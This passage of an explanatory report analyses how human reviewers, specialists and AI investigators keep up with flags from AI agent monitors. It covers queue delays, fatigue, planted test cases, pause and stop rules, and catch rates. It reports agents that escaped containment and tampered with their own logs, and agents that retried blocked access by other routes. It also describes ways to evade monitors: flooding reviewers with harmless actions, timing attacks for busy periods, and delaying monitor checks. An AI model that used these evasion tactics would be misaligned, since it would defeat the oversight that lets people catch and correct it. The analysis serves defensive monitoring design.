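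The later review's daily cost of $500,000 appears to be a computing bill. Running 7,000 processors for 24 hours uses 168,000 processor-hours, which works out at about $3 an hour for each processor. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) asked three infrastructure experts to value the 3 million processor-hours that OpenAI had spent on an earlier inquiry into the July incident. Their estimates of $4 million to $15 million imply a rate of $1.33 to $5 an hour, so computing alone could account for the whole daily cost. Bot Mutiny, relaying a *Guardian* report, also links the figure to the use of AI to sift the records.

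Neither account mentions salaries. The figure probably leaves out pay for the staff who spend up to several days on a case, and almost certainly leaves out the work that falls on others. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, each of which may have to investigate its own systems. The figure may also overstate the extra spending. Forlini says that OpenAI may have run its earlier inquiry on computing diverted from research, and an OpenAI engineer said that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The later review could also have used diverted computing, in which case some research was not done.

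For $500,000 a day, a company could employ about 550 security analysts for eight hours each at the rate calculated above, but they could not replace the computers. OpenAI estimates that one person would need 66 million years of nonstop reading to get through the records. If all 192,900 information security analysts in the United States each spent 1,600 hours a year reading them, they would need nearly 1,900 years.

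But buying more computing power doesn't provide the analysts needed to judge the cases it finds. OpenAI plans to increase the computing power, which could produce more suspicious cases each day. If the AI checks left 2,000 cases and each took an analyst a day, 50 analysts would need 40 working days to review them. A company with money can often rent processors within days, but finding another 50 analysts it trusts with its logs could take much longer.

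### Hours and cover

A team can have plenty of specialist hours and still have no specialist available when it needs one. The biologist in the running example receives an average of five cases a week and has time for ten. If cases arrive independently, more than ten arrive in only about one week in 70, so by that measure the team has more than enough biology time.

But the biologist works only 20 of the week's 168 hours. If agents run all day and night and flags arrive evenly, only 12% of the biology cases arrive while the biologist is at work. If those hours are 9 a.m. to 1 p.m., Monday to Friday, a case that arrives at 1 p.m. on Friday waits 68 hours before anyone who understands it can start reading. Even if the biologist worked full-time, at 40 hours a week, 76% of cases would still arrive outside those hours.

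One seat staffed round the clock takes

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people

and that allows for no holidays, illness or training. At 1,600 hours a year each, it takes about 5.5. Using the cost per hour from the table, a permanent biology seat would cost about $674,000 a year, before any extra pay for nights. Spread over 260 cases, that is about $2,600 each, compared with $154 when only the audit time counts. The people in the seat would spend 10 hours of each week on cases and the other 158 waiting or doing other work.

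Biology is also too broad for one position to cover. A virologist may know little about toxins, and a plant disease specialist may not be able to judge cases involving either viruses or toxins. Permanent cover for three subfields would cost over $2 million a year, even if the total stayed at five cases a week.

Whether a company needs experts on call depends largely on whether a generalist can safely pause the agent. If pausing stops all further harm and does little damage itself, the case can wait until Monday, and the company only needs enough expert hours to cover its caseload. If other people rely on what the agent is running, or the user already has the material, the company may need an expert within minutes. A company could therefore save a lot of money by designing its agents' work so that a pause does little damage.

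### The value of one more hour

When a queue overflows, an extra specialist hour is worth the harm that the additional audits prevent. If t is the hours per case, q the share of waiting cases that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous cases the specialist recognises, and h the harm that recognising one prevents, then

value of an extra hour = q × s × h ÷ t

For cybersecurity in the running example, q is 0.075, s is 0.9 and t is 2, so an expert recognises about 0.034 more dangerous cases with each extra hour. At $113, an extra hour is worth buying if recognising a dangerous case prevents more than about $3,350 of harm. Most companies would value stopping a serious intrusion at far more than that.

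The value of an extra expert hour falls abruptly once the queue is empty. Each week, reading the 14 unread cybersecurity cases would take 28 more hours and identify about one more dangerous case. After that, no cases are left to read. In biology, even the first extra hour has no case waiting, because the biologist already has ten unused hours. Spare hours can go to flags that generalists haven't screened, as the previous section described, but each further hour then goes to a lower-ranked flag and is usually worth less.

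Hiring another generalist wouldn't help with cybersecurity cases either, unless the generalist could settle them alone. The generalist would pass more cases to a specialist who already leaves 14 unread. The specialist would still read 20 cases of about the same quality and catch no more attacks. A company that measured success by the number of flags opened would wrongly conclude that its auditing had improved.

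Extra specialist hours also have to go to the right field. Giving each specialist ten more hours a week would clear only five of the 14 unread cases, while giving all 20 hours to cybersecurity would clear ten.

When an expert is available can matter as much as the expert's field. One hour of a biology expert's time on a Sunday morning may be worth more than ten on a weekday, because it could be the only hour that day when anyone can judge a live case. A company with spare biology time should usually spread it across the week before buying more.

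### What money is slow to fix

Some evidence is classified. A biologist may need to know what a government has learned about a weapons programme before judging whether an agent's advice is new. In the United States, a security clearance requires a government sponsor and a background investigation. The investigation can take months, and paying the candidate more does little to speed it up.

Other evidence is secret for commercial reasons. An agent's transcript may contain a customer's data, working passwords or details of an unreleased model, so a company will hesitate to show it to even a well-qualified consultant. In biology, sharing the case is itself a risk, because every additional reader learns any dangerous information it contains. These restrictions can mean that only a handful of people in a large profession are able to review a particular case.

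Conflicts of interest further reduce the number of available experts. The people who know the most about an AI company's systems tend to work there, and many of them have a financial stake in the audit's outcome. While OpenAI was investigating the July incident, it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which Forlini notes could bring employees and executives very large payouts. This gives outsiders a reason to want someone else to check the findings, though it doesn't show that anyone softened them.

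OpenAI (2026) said in July that it had worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, since the early days of its response. It also asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved. This provides some independence, though OpenAI still controls much of what outsiders can see. In The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*, Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI argues that OpenAI's report is evidence against self-monitoring. He calls for enforceable rules rather than more advisers.

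An expert's independence often conflicts with their access to the logs. An employee can read every log but has a stake in the result, while an independent virologist may not be allowed to read any. Companies can do some of the slow work before an incident by agreeing contracts, arranging clearances and deciding who may see what. If they first contact an expert during an incident, that expert will probably spend the crucial hours on paperwork.

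### Playbooks, on-call experts and shared pools

A *playbook* is a set of written instructions that lets a generalist handle a familiar kind of case. An OpenAI agent collecting public data on medical spending was denied access to an Australian government site and then tried another way in. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitoring system should treat such a retry as a warning sign. His advice could be a playbook entry, because a generalist can check for that pattern without understanding how the second route worked.

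A playbook can quickly save specialists more time than it takes to write. Suppose a specialist spends 40 hours writing one that lets generalists settle three of the week's 34 cybersecurity cases. This saves six specialist hours a week, which makes up for the writing time in about seven weeks.

But a playbook works best on cases the specialist already understands. Arora also warns about agents that gradually gain access to more systems without any single step looking dramatic, and a generalist with a checklist would probably clear each step. The retry rule would produce many false alarms, because an agent that meets a broken link and tries a permitted alternative behaves in much the same way. An agent that learned the playbook could also try to avoid its patterns. In biology, a list of worrying topics would catch the textbook material and could miss the dull but useful advice. Playbooks are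 therefore better at freeing specialists from routine cases than at replacing them on unfamiliar ones.

*On-call experts* provide cover without a permanent seat. The bureau notes that security analysts already sometimes have to be on call outside normal hours. Suppose a company pays biologists a retainer of $10 (an invented figure) for every hour that one of them is on call, plus $154 per audit. Continuous cover then costs about $128,000 a year, or $490 per case, which is less than a fifth of the price of the permanent seat.

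One person on call is usually enough for five cases a week. Each case takes two hours, so the expert is already busy when about 6% of new cases arrive. But nobody can be on call every night, so several people have to share the rota, and the quality of the answer depends on whose turn it is. If a toxin specialist is on call when a virology case arrives, the company has paid for a quick answer that may be wrong. The expert also needs secure access to the evidence from home, which raises the problem of secrecy again. On-call work suits fields with few urgent cases. It would not work in cybersecurity, where the weekly cases already need 68 hours.

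A *shared pool* would let several companies pay for the same experts. Suppose five companies share one permanent seat, and each has five biology cases a week. Each company would pay about $135,000 a year, or $520 per case, and the experts would be occupied for 50 hours a week instead of 10. The seat would be busy when about 30% of new cases arrive, which is tolerable when most audits take two hours.

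Experts in a shared pool might also see attacks that no single company can. Arora says that when agents from different companies interact, each company may have only part of the record. Experts who reviewed cases for all five companies could notice the same pattern at each one.

The 30% assumes that the companies' cases arrive independently, but several companies could deploy the same model or use the same vulnerable software. If one flaw produced ten cases at each company in the same afternoon, the pool would face 100 hours of work with one seat. The companies would also have to show their failures to people who work for their competitors, and they might disagree about whose case came first. A pool run by an independent body would ease some of that distrust, but its experts would still need access to all five companies' logs. Pools look most promising for rare biology cases, where each company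 needs an expert to be available more than it needs many hours of expert work.

### AI investigators

An AI investigator could work on many cases at once and at any hour. It can already answer some questions that human specialists can't.

The best-known evidence in biology is *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology labs, many with images. Expert virologists with internet access got an average of 22.1% right on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. Later models have scored higher, including Grok 4, for which xAI reported about 60% later that year.

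A good score on such a test shows that a model has much of the knowledge an audit needs, but the model could still be far too suspicious or too trusting when it judges a case. Each test question contains the relevant facts and has an answer that experts have agreed on. A flagged transcript may leave out who the user is, what they already know and whether their lab approved the work, and it may contain a false account written to mislead the reader. The test also asks how to fix an experiment, while an auditor has to decide whether fixing it would give a particular person dangerous help that they couldn't get elsewhere.

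The mix of cases also differs from that of an exam. Almost all the cases an investigator sees are harmless, so one that wrongly flagged 40% of harmless biology cases would be a nuisance, even though 60% is a good score on an exam full of hard questions.

Companies already use AI on real cybersecurity cases. OpenAI ran Codex and other agents over more than 7 billion logs in its first inquiry into the July incident, according to Forlini. If the work was worth about $7 million, which she calls a safe bet, it cost roughly a tenth of a cent per log. The later review uses a series of AI checks to narrow down records too numerous for people to read, and employees then study each suspicious case and make the final judgement.

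OpenAI also uses AI to speed up people's own investigations. In an October 2026 article promoting a fast mode of Codex, OpenAI presents the tool as a "copilot" and describes engineers who investigate several possible causes of a failure at once and get answers within minutes. If, for example, AI help cut the specialist's time per case from two hours to one, the 40 hours in the running example would cover all 34 cybersecurity cases, with six hours left over, and the specialist would still decide each case.

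An AI investigator doesn't have to match a specialist to be useful on cases that no expert would otherwise read. In an average week, about one of the 14 unread cybersecurity cases is dangerous, so an investigator that recognised 60% of dangerous cases would catch about 0.6 more attacks a week.

A practical objection is that the AI may refuse to help. Straight Arrow reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the July attack after finding that safety restrictions prevented leading US commercial models from doing so. The evidence in a cybersecurity case often looks like a request for help with hacking, and biology cases are likely to cause the same problem. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure, which also keeps stolen credentials from leaving the company. An AI developer can give its investigators a less restricted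 version of its model, but must then protect that version from misuse.

The records may also be false. The Indian Express reports that roughly one in five of the agents in the July incident tried to tamper with their own activity records. An AI or human investigator who reads only those records could confidently reach a wrong conclusion. The remedy for both is to keep a separate record that the agents cannot edit.

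The watchdog and the AI investigator may miss the same dangerous actions, particularly if the same company trained both on similar data. Suppose a watchdog catches 80% of dangerous actions, and an investigator searches everything it didn't flag. An investigator that catches 80% of the missed actions raises the total to 96%. One that shares most of the watchdog's weaknesses and catches only 20% of them raises it to 84%. These two investigators could have the same score on a general test.

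Shared weaknesses also affect flagged cases. If the watchdog raises a false alarm because it misinterprets a lab technique, an investigator built on the same model may make the same mistake and confirm the flag. If the agent is also a copy of that model, the investigator may accept its excuse because the two tend to produce and accept the same arguments. Using a model from a different developer should help, but it may still make some of the same errors because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

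Human specialists also make mistakes. According to The Indian Express's summary, METR's list of ways a monitoring system can fail includes a person wrongly clearing an action that the monitor had correctly caught. But a virologist probably makes different mistakes from a language model, so the virologist is more useful as a second opinion than an equally accurate copy of the monitor would be.

A company can measure the problem by giving the investigator known dangerous cases the watchdog missed and harmless cases it wrongly flagged. The results will differ by field, and the company will need to repeat the test whenever either model changes. Specialists have to write and check many of these cases, so the company still needs some of their time. In cybersecurity, it could start the investigator on the 14 cases that nobody reads, with test cases mixed in. In biology, where the specialist has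 unused hours, it makes more sense for the AI to prepare cases overnight and the biologist to decide them in the morning, while the agent stays paused.

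## Delay and fatigue when flags outnumber reviewers

The generalists in the running example get more than twice as many flags as they can review, so their queue grows. Even a team with enough reviewers for its average load can keep a flag waiting for a day, because flags arrive irregularly and reviewers can't use spare time from quiet hours in busy ones.

### Why waits grow sharply near full capacity

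Suppose one reviewer closes an average of four cases an hour, and λ new cases arrive per hour on average. The simplest standard model of a queue gives

mean time from arrival to verdict = 1 / (4 − λ) hours

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a verdict | One case in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 80% | 1.25 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 3.8 | 95% | 5 hours | 15 hours |
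| 3.96 | 99% | 25 hours | 75 hours |

Arrivals rise by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom one, but the mean time to a verdict rises twentyfold, because a reviewer near capacity clears backlogs slowly. Suppose a busy morning leaves ten extra cases. At 3.2 arrivals an hour, the reviewer reduces the backlog by 0.8 cases an hour and clears it in about 12 hours. At 3.96 arrivals an hour, the reviewer reduces it by only 0.04 cases an hour and needs 250 hours, and other busy mornings will add to the backlog before then.

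The model, called the *M/M/1 queue*, has one reviewer, who takes cases in order of arrival, and no limit on how many cases can wait. Cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and none leaves without a verdict. Review times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 minutes, so many reviews are short and a few are long. The averages describe a queue that has run long enough to reach a steady state.

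Real flags probably break these assumptions in ways that lengthen waits. One misconfigured tool can set off dozens of flags at once. Review times may also vary more than the model allows. If 90% of cases took 5 minutes and 10% took 105, the mean review time would still be 15 minutes, but at 3.8 arrivals an hour the average wait before review would be nearly 12 hours, compared with 4.75 hours in the basic model.

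Sharing a queue greatly reduces delay. When four reviewers each receive 3.8 cases an hour in separate queues, a case takes an average of 5 hours to get a verdict. If they draw from one queue, the average falls to about 1.4 hours for the same total work, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has cases waiting. Generalists can easily share a queue, but a biologist and an intrusion analyst can't, which is another reason specialist queues are slow.

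Once arrivals exceed four an hour, the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing. At five an hour, it grows by one case every hour. In the running example, the backlog after ten weeks is 5,240 flags, and a new flag at the back would wait about 11 weeks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues list this kind of saturation among the failures of multi-agent systems in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government.

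Triage can keep waits short for the most important flags even when reviewers can't keep up. If each generalist always opens the highest-ranked flag next, a flag in the top tenth waits about 19 minutes on average during working hours, however long the queue behind it gets. The whole backlog builds up in the lower half of the ranking, which the generalists never open.

### Sending fewer cases to busy experts

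A team can also keep the queue short by being more selective about what it adds. Lykouris and Weng studied this for content moderation in *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*. Their algorithm decides whether to take a post down for now, whether to send it to human reviewers, and which waiting post the reviewers should open next. The longer the queue, the greater the expected harm from a wrong automatic decision must be before the algorithm adds another post.

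Lykouris and Weng compared this with the usual practice of using risk thresholds that stay the same whether reviewers are idle or overloaded. In simulations using online comment data, their algorithm made substantially fewer wrong decisions. They also proved that its losses stay close to those of an idealised benchmark. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, point out that this benchmark assumes reviewers examine every admitted post immediately. Their own benchmark is the best possible policy under the same queue.

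Saketos and colleagues consider a language model that answers questions, each with a level of confidence. Their policy decides whether to accept the answer or send the question to an expert. It sends the question when

e × (1 − a) > r + m

where e is the cost of a wrong answer, a is the model's accuracy at that level of confidence, r is the cost of an expert review, and m is the extra waiting that one more case would cause, now and later.

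In an invented example, the expert finishes a case in half of the rounds. A wrong answer counts as a loss of 100 units, a review as 5, and each round that a case waits as 1. With an empty queue, m is 1, so the policy sends the expert any question on which the model is less than 94% accurate. With ten cases waiting, m is 21 and the cutoff falls to 74%. With thirty waiting, it falls to 34%, so the policy accepts some answers that are more likely wrong than right. Accounting for questions that arrive later would lower the cutoffs further.

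The model's accuracy is unknown at the start, and the policy can estimate it only from the questions it sends to experts, after they answer. If the policy used its best estimate, a few lucky right answers from the model could make it stop sending a whole class of questions, and it would then get no evidence to correct the mistake. It therefore uses the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the evidence, so it sends more questions when evidence is scarce.

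Saketos and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the extra loss from this learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so quadrupling the questions roughly doubles the loss.

One test used 50,000 medical exam questions answered by a small Qwen model to compare a policy that considers the queue with a similar policy that ignores it. Considering the queue brought no benefit when the simulated expert could always finish a case before the next question arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when the expert was slower.

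The same approach could work for flags. A watchdog could send doubtful cases to generalists when reviewers have time and apply an automatic rule to them when reviewers are busy. But the proofs assume that questions arrive at random, whereas an agent that could guess when reviewers were busy might save its worst actions for then. Both papers also assume that a human reviewer discovers the truth about every case, which is least realistic when the queue is long.

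### How rarity and hurry lower the catch rate

When 3.8 flags arrive an hour, a reviewer who spends 43 seconds less on each one cuts the average time to a verdict from 5 hours to 2.5, which creates a strong incentive to hurry.

The best evidence on the effects of hurrying comes from the patent examiners mentioned earlier, who search less and grant more patents after a promotion cuts their time per application. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual US examiners through promotions, each of which cut that time by roughly 10% to 15%. Because the study compared each examiner's work before and after promotion, the promotion of lenient examiners can't alone explain the result. The extra patents seemed weaker, judging by how the European and Japanese offices treated the same inventions.

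Experienced professionals made these decisions in their actual work, which makes the result hard to dismiss. But a promotion changes more than an examiner's time allowance, including how much supervision the examiner gets, so the time allowance may not explain the whole effect.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers gave up sooner, often in less time than it would normally take to find one.

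Even with perfect triage, only 4 of the 480 flags that the generalists open each week are dangerous, or just under 1%. If this rarity led them to pass on 70% of dangerous flags instead of 90%, the overall catch rate would fall from 0.648 to about 0.50. The real effect could be smaller, because reading a transcript for 15 minutes is very different from glancing at a picture, or larger, because the volunteers knew exactly what they were looking for.

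A more precise watchdog saves reviewers' time. If the effect carries over at all, reviewers should also search more carefully, because they will find something more often. The specialists already benefit from this, since 7.5% of their cases are dangerous.

Turan, an independent researcher, combined workload and escalation in a simulation for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026). Turan labelled 83 of the 125 coding-agent actions in the data set as needing approval or blocking. A guard, a watchdog that can hold an action for approval, scores each action from 0 to 100, sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, and lets the rest proceed.

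The reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of reviews and then gets worse:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore recognises every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The share recognised falls to about half by the fiftieth review and is one in five from the sixty-fifth onwards. Turan then varied the guard's threshold to see how many dangerous actions got through.

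| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was worse than sending about two-thirds in all three cases. Turan says plainly that this result follows from the assumed formula and is not a finding about people. The formula has no term for rest, and nobody fitted the 0.02 to real reviewers. The test set also contains far more danger than real work does. The simulation is still useful because the objection to escalating everything doesn't depend on the exact formula. If extra reviews make a person worse at the reviews that matter, at some point another escalation does more harm than good.

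An attacker can also exploit reviewer fatigue. In another simulation, an agent hides one malicious action among harmless ones. A cautious guard sends 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer. With 50 harmless actions, that makes 44 reviews, 19 more than the reviewer's capacity of 25, and the attack succeeds about 40% of the time. A guard that sends 26% does not tire the reviewer until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions. With 250, both guards fail about 80% of the time.

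There is little direct evidence from security teams. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, write that 71% of security operations staff experience burnout and that analysts routinely miss critical signals. This is an opinion piece, and the burnout figure doesn't measure how often analysts miss signals. It makes sense for a company to measure how load affects its own reviewers.

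### Planting known dangerous cases

Airports have long tested screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screeners notice. A company that reviews agents can similarly add transcripts of actions known to be dangerous to the ordinary review queue. The share that reviewers recognise is an estimate of their catch rate. According to Diario TI, OpenAI already tests its automated monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Much of the same material could also be used to test human reviewers.

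Suppose the company in the running example replaces 20 of its 480 weekly audits with planted cases. The generalists spend five hours a week reviewing these and skip the 20 lowest-ranked flags they would otherwise have opened. After five weeks they have judged 100 planted cases and at most 20 real dangerous ones. If they recognise 85 of the 100 planted cases, their true catch rate on cases like these is probably between 77% and 91%.

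The planted cases would be enough to notice a serious problem in the team but not to rank its members, because each generalist would have seen only 25 of them. Someone who caught 21 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 65% to 94%.

The most useful comparisons are between early and late in the day, and between busy and quiet weeks. If the team catches 90% of planted cases in the first hour and 70% in the last, it should shorten its shifts or put the most dangerous flags at the start. The company could use these catch rates to replace Turan's assumed formula with a curve for its own staff. It should also plant convincing false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who escalated everything would get a perfect score.

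Planting raises the share of dangerous cases in the generalists' queue from 0.8% to 5%. If rarity makes people careless, the planted cases should make them more careful. This is a benefit, but it means the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. If the company stopped planting to save five hours a week, the rate could fall without anyone knowing.

Reviewers may also learn to spot the planted cases. A synthetic transcript might have unusually tidy file names or an employee nobody has heard of, and a reviewer who recognises the test gets credit for catching the attack. Rewriting old incidents with current projects and real permissions makes the planted cases harder to recognise. The system has to reveal the test as soon as the reviewer gives a verdict, before anyone revokes real passwords or wakes a colleague.

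Planted cases test a reviewer's attention best when the right answer is clear. If sensible people would disagree about a case, the result reflects the reviewer's tolerance for risk more than their attention. Turan had three AI personas label the 125 actions, and their agreement was only moderate. One called 87 safe and another only 45.

### What happens to a flag that nobody has reached

The generalists leave 524 flags a week unopened. For each one, the protocol can let the agent continue, hold it, or stop it. A held agent keeps its work and resumes if a reviewer clears it. Stopping an agent ends the run, so harmless work has to start again.

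Suppose a flag has a 0.4% chance of being right, as in the running example, and a dangerous agent would do $100,000 of damage soon after being flagged. Holding a harmless agent costs $20 an hour in delayed work, and stopping one costs $200. These dollar amounts are invented. The table shows the expected cost of each choice for the three waits calculated earlier.

| Time to a verdict | Let the agent carry on | Hold it | Stop it |
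|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 hours | $400 | $25 | $200 |
| 5 hours | $400 | $100 | $200 |
| 25 hours | $400 | $500 | $200 |

The best choice shifts from holding to stopping as reviewers get slower. If the possible damage were only $10,000, letting the agent carry on would cost $40, and a hold would be worthwhile only if a verdict arrived within two hours. A company shouldn't use one default for all its flags, and it may need to change the defaults when the queue gets long.

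A team often can't predict the wait. With these numbers, it could hold the agent for ten hours, when the hold has cost as much as a stop, and then stop it if no one has reviewed the flag. That never costs more than twice what the better of the two choices would have cost. A time limit also prevents a worse outcome, in which an agent with a low-ranked flag stays on hold for weeks because reviewers never reach it. That agent has effectively been stopped, though no one decided to stop it or told its owner.

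False stops cause harm that the $200 doesn't include. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can leave the data unusable. Employees whose harmless jobs keep getting stopped will ask for exemptions or work somewhere the watchdog doesn't cover, and a manager under pressure may raise the threshold until the complaints end. These reactions make the watchdog less likely to catch the next real attack.

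Letting flagged actions run and stopping them late usually does less damage than holding them for review on an average day, but far more on a bad day. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal Meta agent that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. If an action can't be undone, holding it for review makes sense even when the flag is probably wrong. If the agent is editing a file that has a backup, it can usually continue while the flag awaits review.

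The default also changes what an attacker gains by flooding the queue with harmless actions. If agents carry on while awaiting review, the malicious action goes through before anyone checks it. If every flagged agent has to wait, flooding can halt the company's own work, and someone will be tempted to approve the backlog in bulk. Reviewers can partly address this by treating many flags from one agent as a single case and holding only that agent. The harmless actions then draw attention to the attacker instead of taking up the reviewer's time. This fails if the attacker can spread the flags across many agents.

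### OpenAI's paging, pause and stop rules

OpenAI has described its defaults in more detail than most companies. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets out what happens when monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm.

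The September incident, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot, showed how the rule could fail. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within minutes, but the automatic stop that people expected to end the run failed. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff eventually shut the run down by hand.

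By the end of October, OpenAI's top-priority alerts usually reached its security and training teams within 15 minutes where paging was switched on. False alarms limit how widely paging is used. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. For other traffic, OpenAI pages people only during working hours, and paging is off for internal use of its coding agent, Codex.

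Limiting alerts to working hours is a reasonable response to a noisy monitor, since people woken every night by false alarms soon stop paying attention. But it leaves the affected traffic uncovered for most of the week. If working hours end at 6 p.m. on Friday and resume at 9 a.m. on Monday, an alert raised just after they end waits almost 63 hours.

Automatic pauses could cover those hours. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts already pause the affected work while people investigate. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This condition is well chosen because acknowledging an alert doesn't dismiss it, so in September the timer would have kept running while the reviewer was unsure.

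How often the timer ran out would depend on the queue. In the simple model with four reviews an hour, 90% of cases take longer than 30 minutes to settle when 3.8 arrive per hour. Even with one case every two hours, 17% do, mostly because of the time the review itself takes. The safeguard therefore works only if critical alerts are rare and are reviewed before everything else. If most of them are false, the false alarms that would have woken staff will instead stop research jobs overnight. That is probably the better failure for frontier training, but outsiders can't judge because OpenAI hasn't published its false alarm rates.

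Stopping a job is now fast. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that authorises research jobs to use its models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job has an identifier, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once Control Room receives an instruction to stop a job, the models stop producing output for it within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores authorisations to handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

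Control Room doesn't depend on the job's own code to carry out a stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the underlying program may keep running but gets nothing more from the model. The agent then can't choose new actions, but a script it has already started may continue, so somebody still has to check what is running.

The 35 seconds needed to stop the model also begin only when a person or an automatic monitor gives the instruction. If the planned timer and Control Room had both worked in September, the run would have ended about 46 minutes after the agent's first escape: up to 15 minutes to raise the flag, 30 for the timer and less than one to stop the model. The actual run lasted about two hours longer. Nearly all of the 46 minutes would have gone to noticing the problem and deciding what to do, so stopping the model instantly would make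 little difference.

The delay before a flag is raised can matter more than the delay in reviewing it. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July, before OpenAI expanded it. Diario TI reports that the monitor ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to act. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI now also checks whenever an agent summarises its earlier work, and is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for frontier training and internal Codex use.

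If Control Room fails, it denies every request, and research that depends on the models halts. OpenAI has accepted the risk of an expensive false stop in that case, but not yet for most unanswered alerts, where the agent generally keeps running. This difference may be sensible, because a central service should rarely fail, while monitors often raise false alarms. But CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were mistakes. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether it stops too many jobs or too few.

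## How the audit budget limits which attacks are caught

A fast way to stop an agent helps only if someone recognises the danger. In the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, according to Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, in *Don’t Bury your Head in Warnings*, the detection systems raised alarms, but staff missed them among all the others. The company in the running example could fail in the same way, and the argument that its budget limits what it catches takes three steps:

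1. People catch only the dangerous actions they audit.
2. The audit budget fixes how many actions they audit.
3. If they start with the most suspicious actions, the budget also fixes the lowest score they reach, and with it the share of dangerous actions they see.

Automatic blocks can stop actions that nobody audits, so the argument covers only what people catch.

### From the budget to the catch rate

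Earlier calculations assumed perfect triage, with all four dangerous flags among the 480 that the generalists open. Suppose instead that the top 480 contain 65% of the week's dangerous actions. The developers may have set the watchdog's threshold to catch 80%, but the effective threshold is the score of the 480th flag, so the generalists see only 65%.

A *ROC curve* (short for receiver operating characteristic) shows the trade-offs available with a watchdog by plotting its catch rate against its false alarm rate at every threshold. At a very high threshold, the watchdog flags almost nothing and both rates are close to zero. As the threshold falls, it flags more dangerous actions and more harmless ones, until it flags everything and both rates reach 100%.

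The team has time for only the audits at the far left of this curve. About 477 of its 480 audits go to harmless actions, which is 0.048% of all harmless actions (the false alarm rate). The AUC, the measure of ranking from the sepsis study, is the area under the whole curve, including the part that describes audits nobody will do. Two watchdogs' AUCs could therefore differ by less than 0.0005 even if one put every dangerous action in the top 480 and the other put none there.

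A good catch rate at a higher false alarm rate can be just as misleading. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates a detector that catches 62% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 5%. That rate would produce 50,000 false alarms a week in the running example. The detector's scores follow one bell curve for attacks and another for harmless events. If the curves have the same width, the detector would catch only about 9% of attacks at the 0.048% false alarm rate the team has time to handle.

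The next table uses an invented curve that passes through the example's two points, 65% at 480 audits and 80% at 1,004. Generalists and specialists each recognise 90% of the dangerous cases they see.

| Audits per week | Dangerous actions that get an audit | Chance of catching one attack | Chance of catching at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 35% | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 240 | 50% | 0.41 | 0.79 |
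| 480 | 65% | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| 1,004 | 80% | 0.65 | 0.96 |

The team runs out of flagged actions after 1,004 audits. The first 120 audits reach 35% of the dangerous actions, while the last 524 add only 15 percentage points.

The cutoff can also move without anyone deciding to move it. If the company ran twice as many agents with the same reviewers, 480 audits would cover only the top 240 actions in every million. The chance of catching an attack would fall from 0.53 to 0.41, even though the watchdog and the reviewers were as good as before.

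The table's figures apply when specialists read every case they receive. But in cybersecurity they have time for only 20 of their 34 cases, and if they choose those 20 at random, the 0.53 falls to 0.31.

### A model in which more review catches less

Aljumaily and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their model has three detectors, which watch a network, its computers and its industrial equipment, and an attack is detected if any of them raises an alarm. Together they detect 98.4% of attacks and raise false alarms on 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts then review some of the alarms. Of those they review, they recognise 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms.

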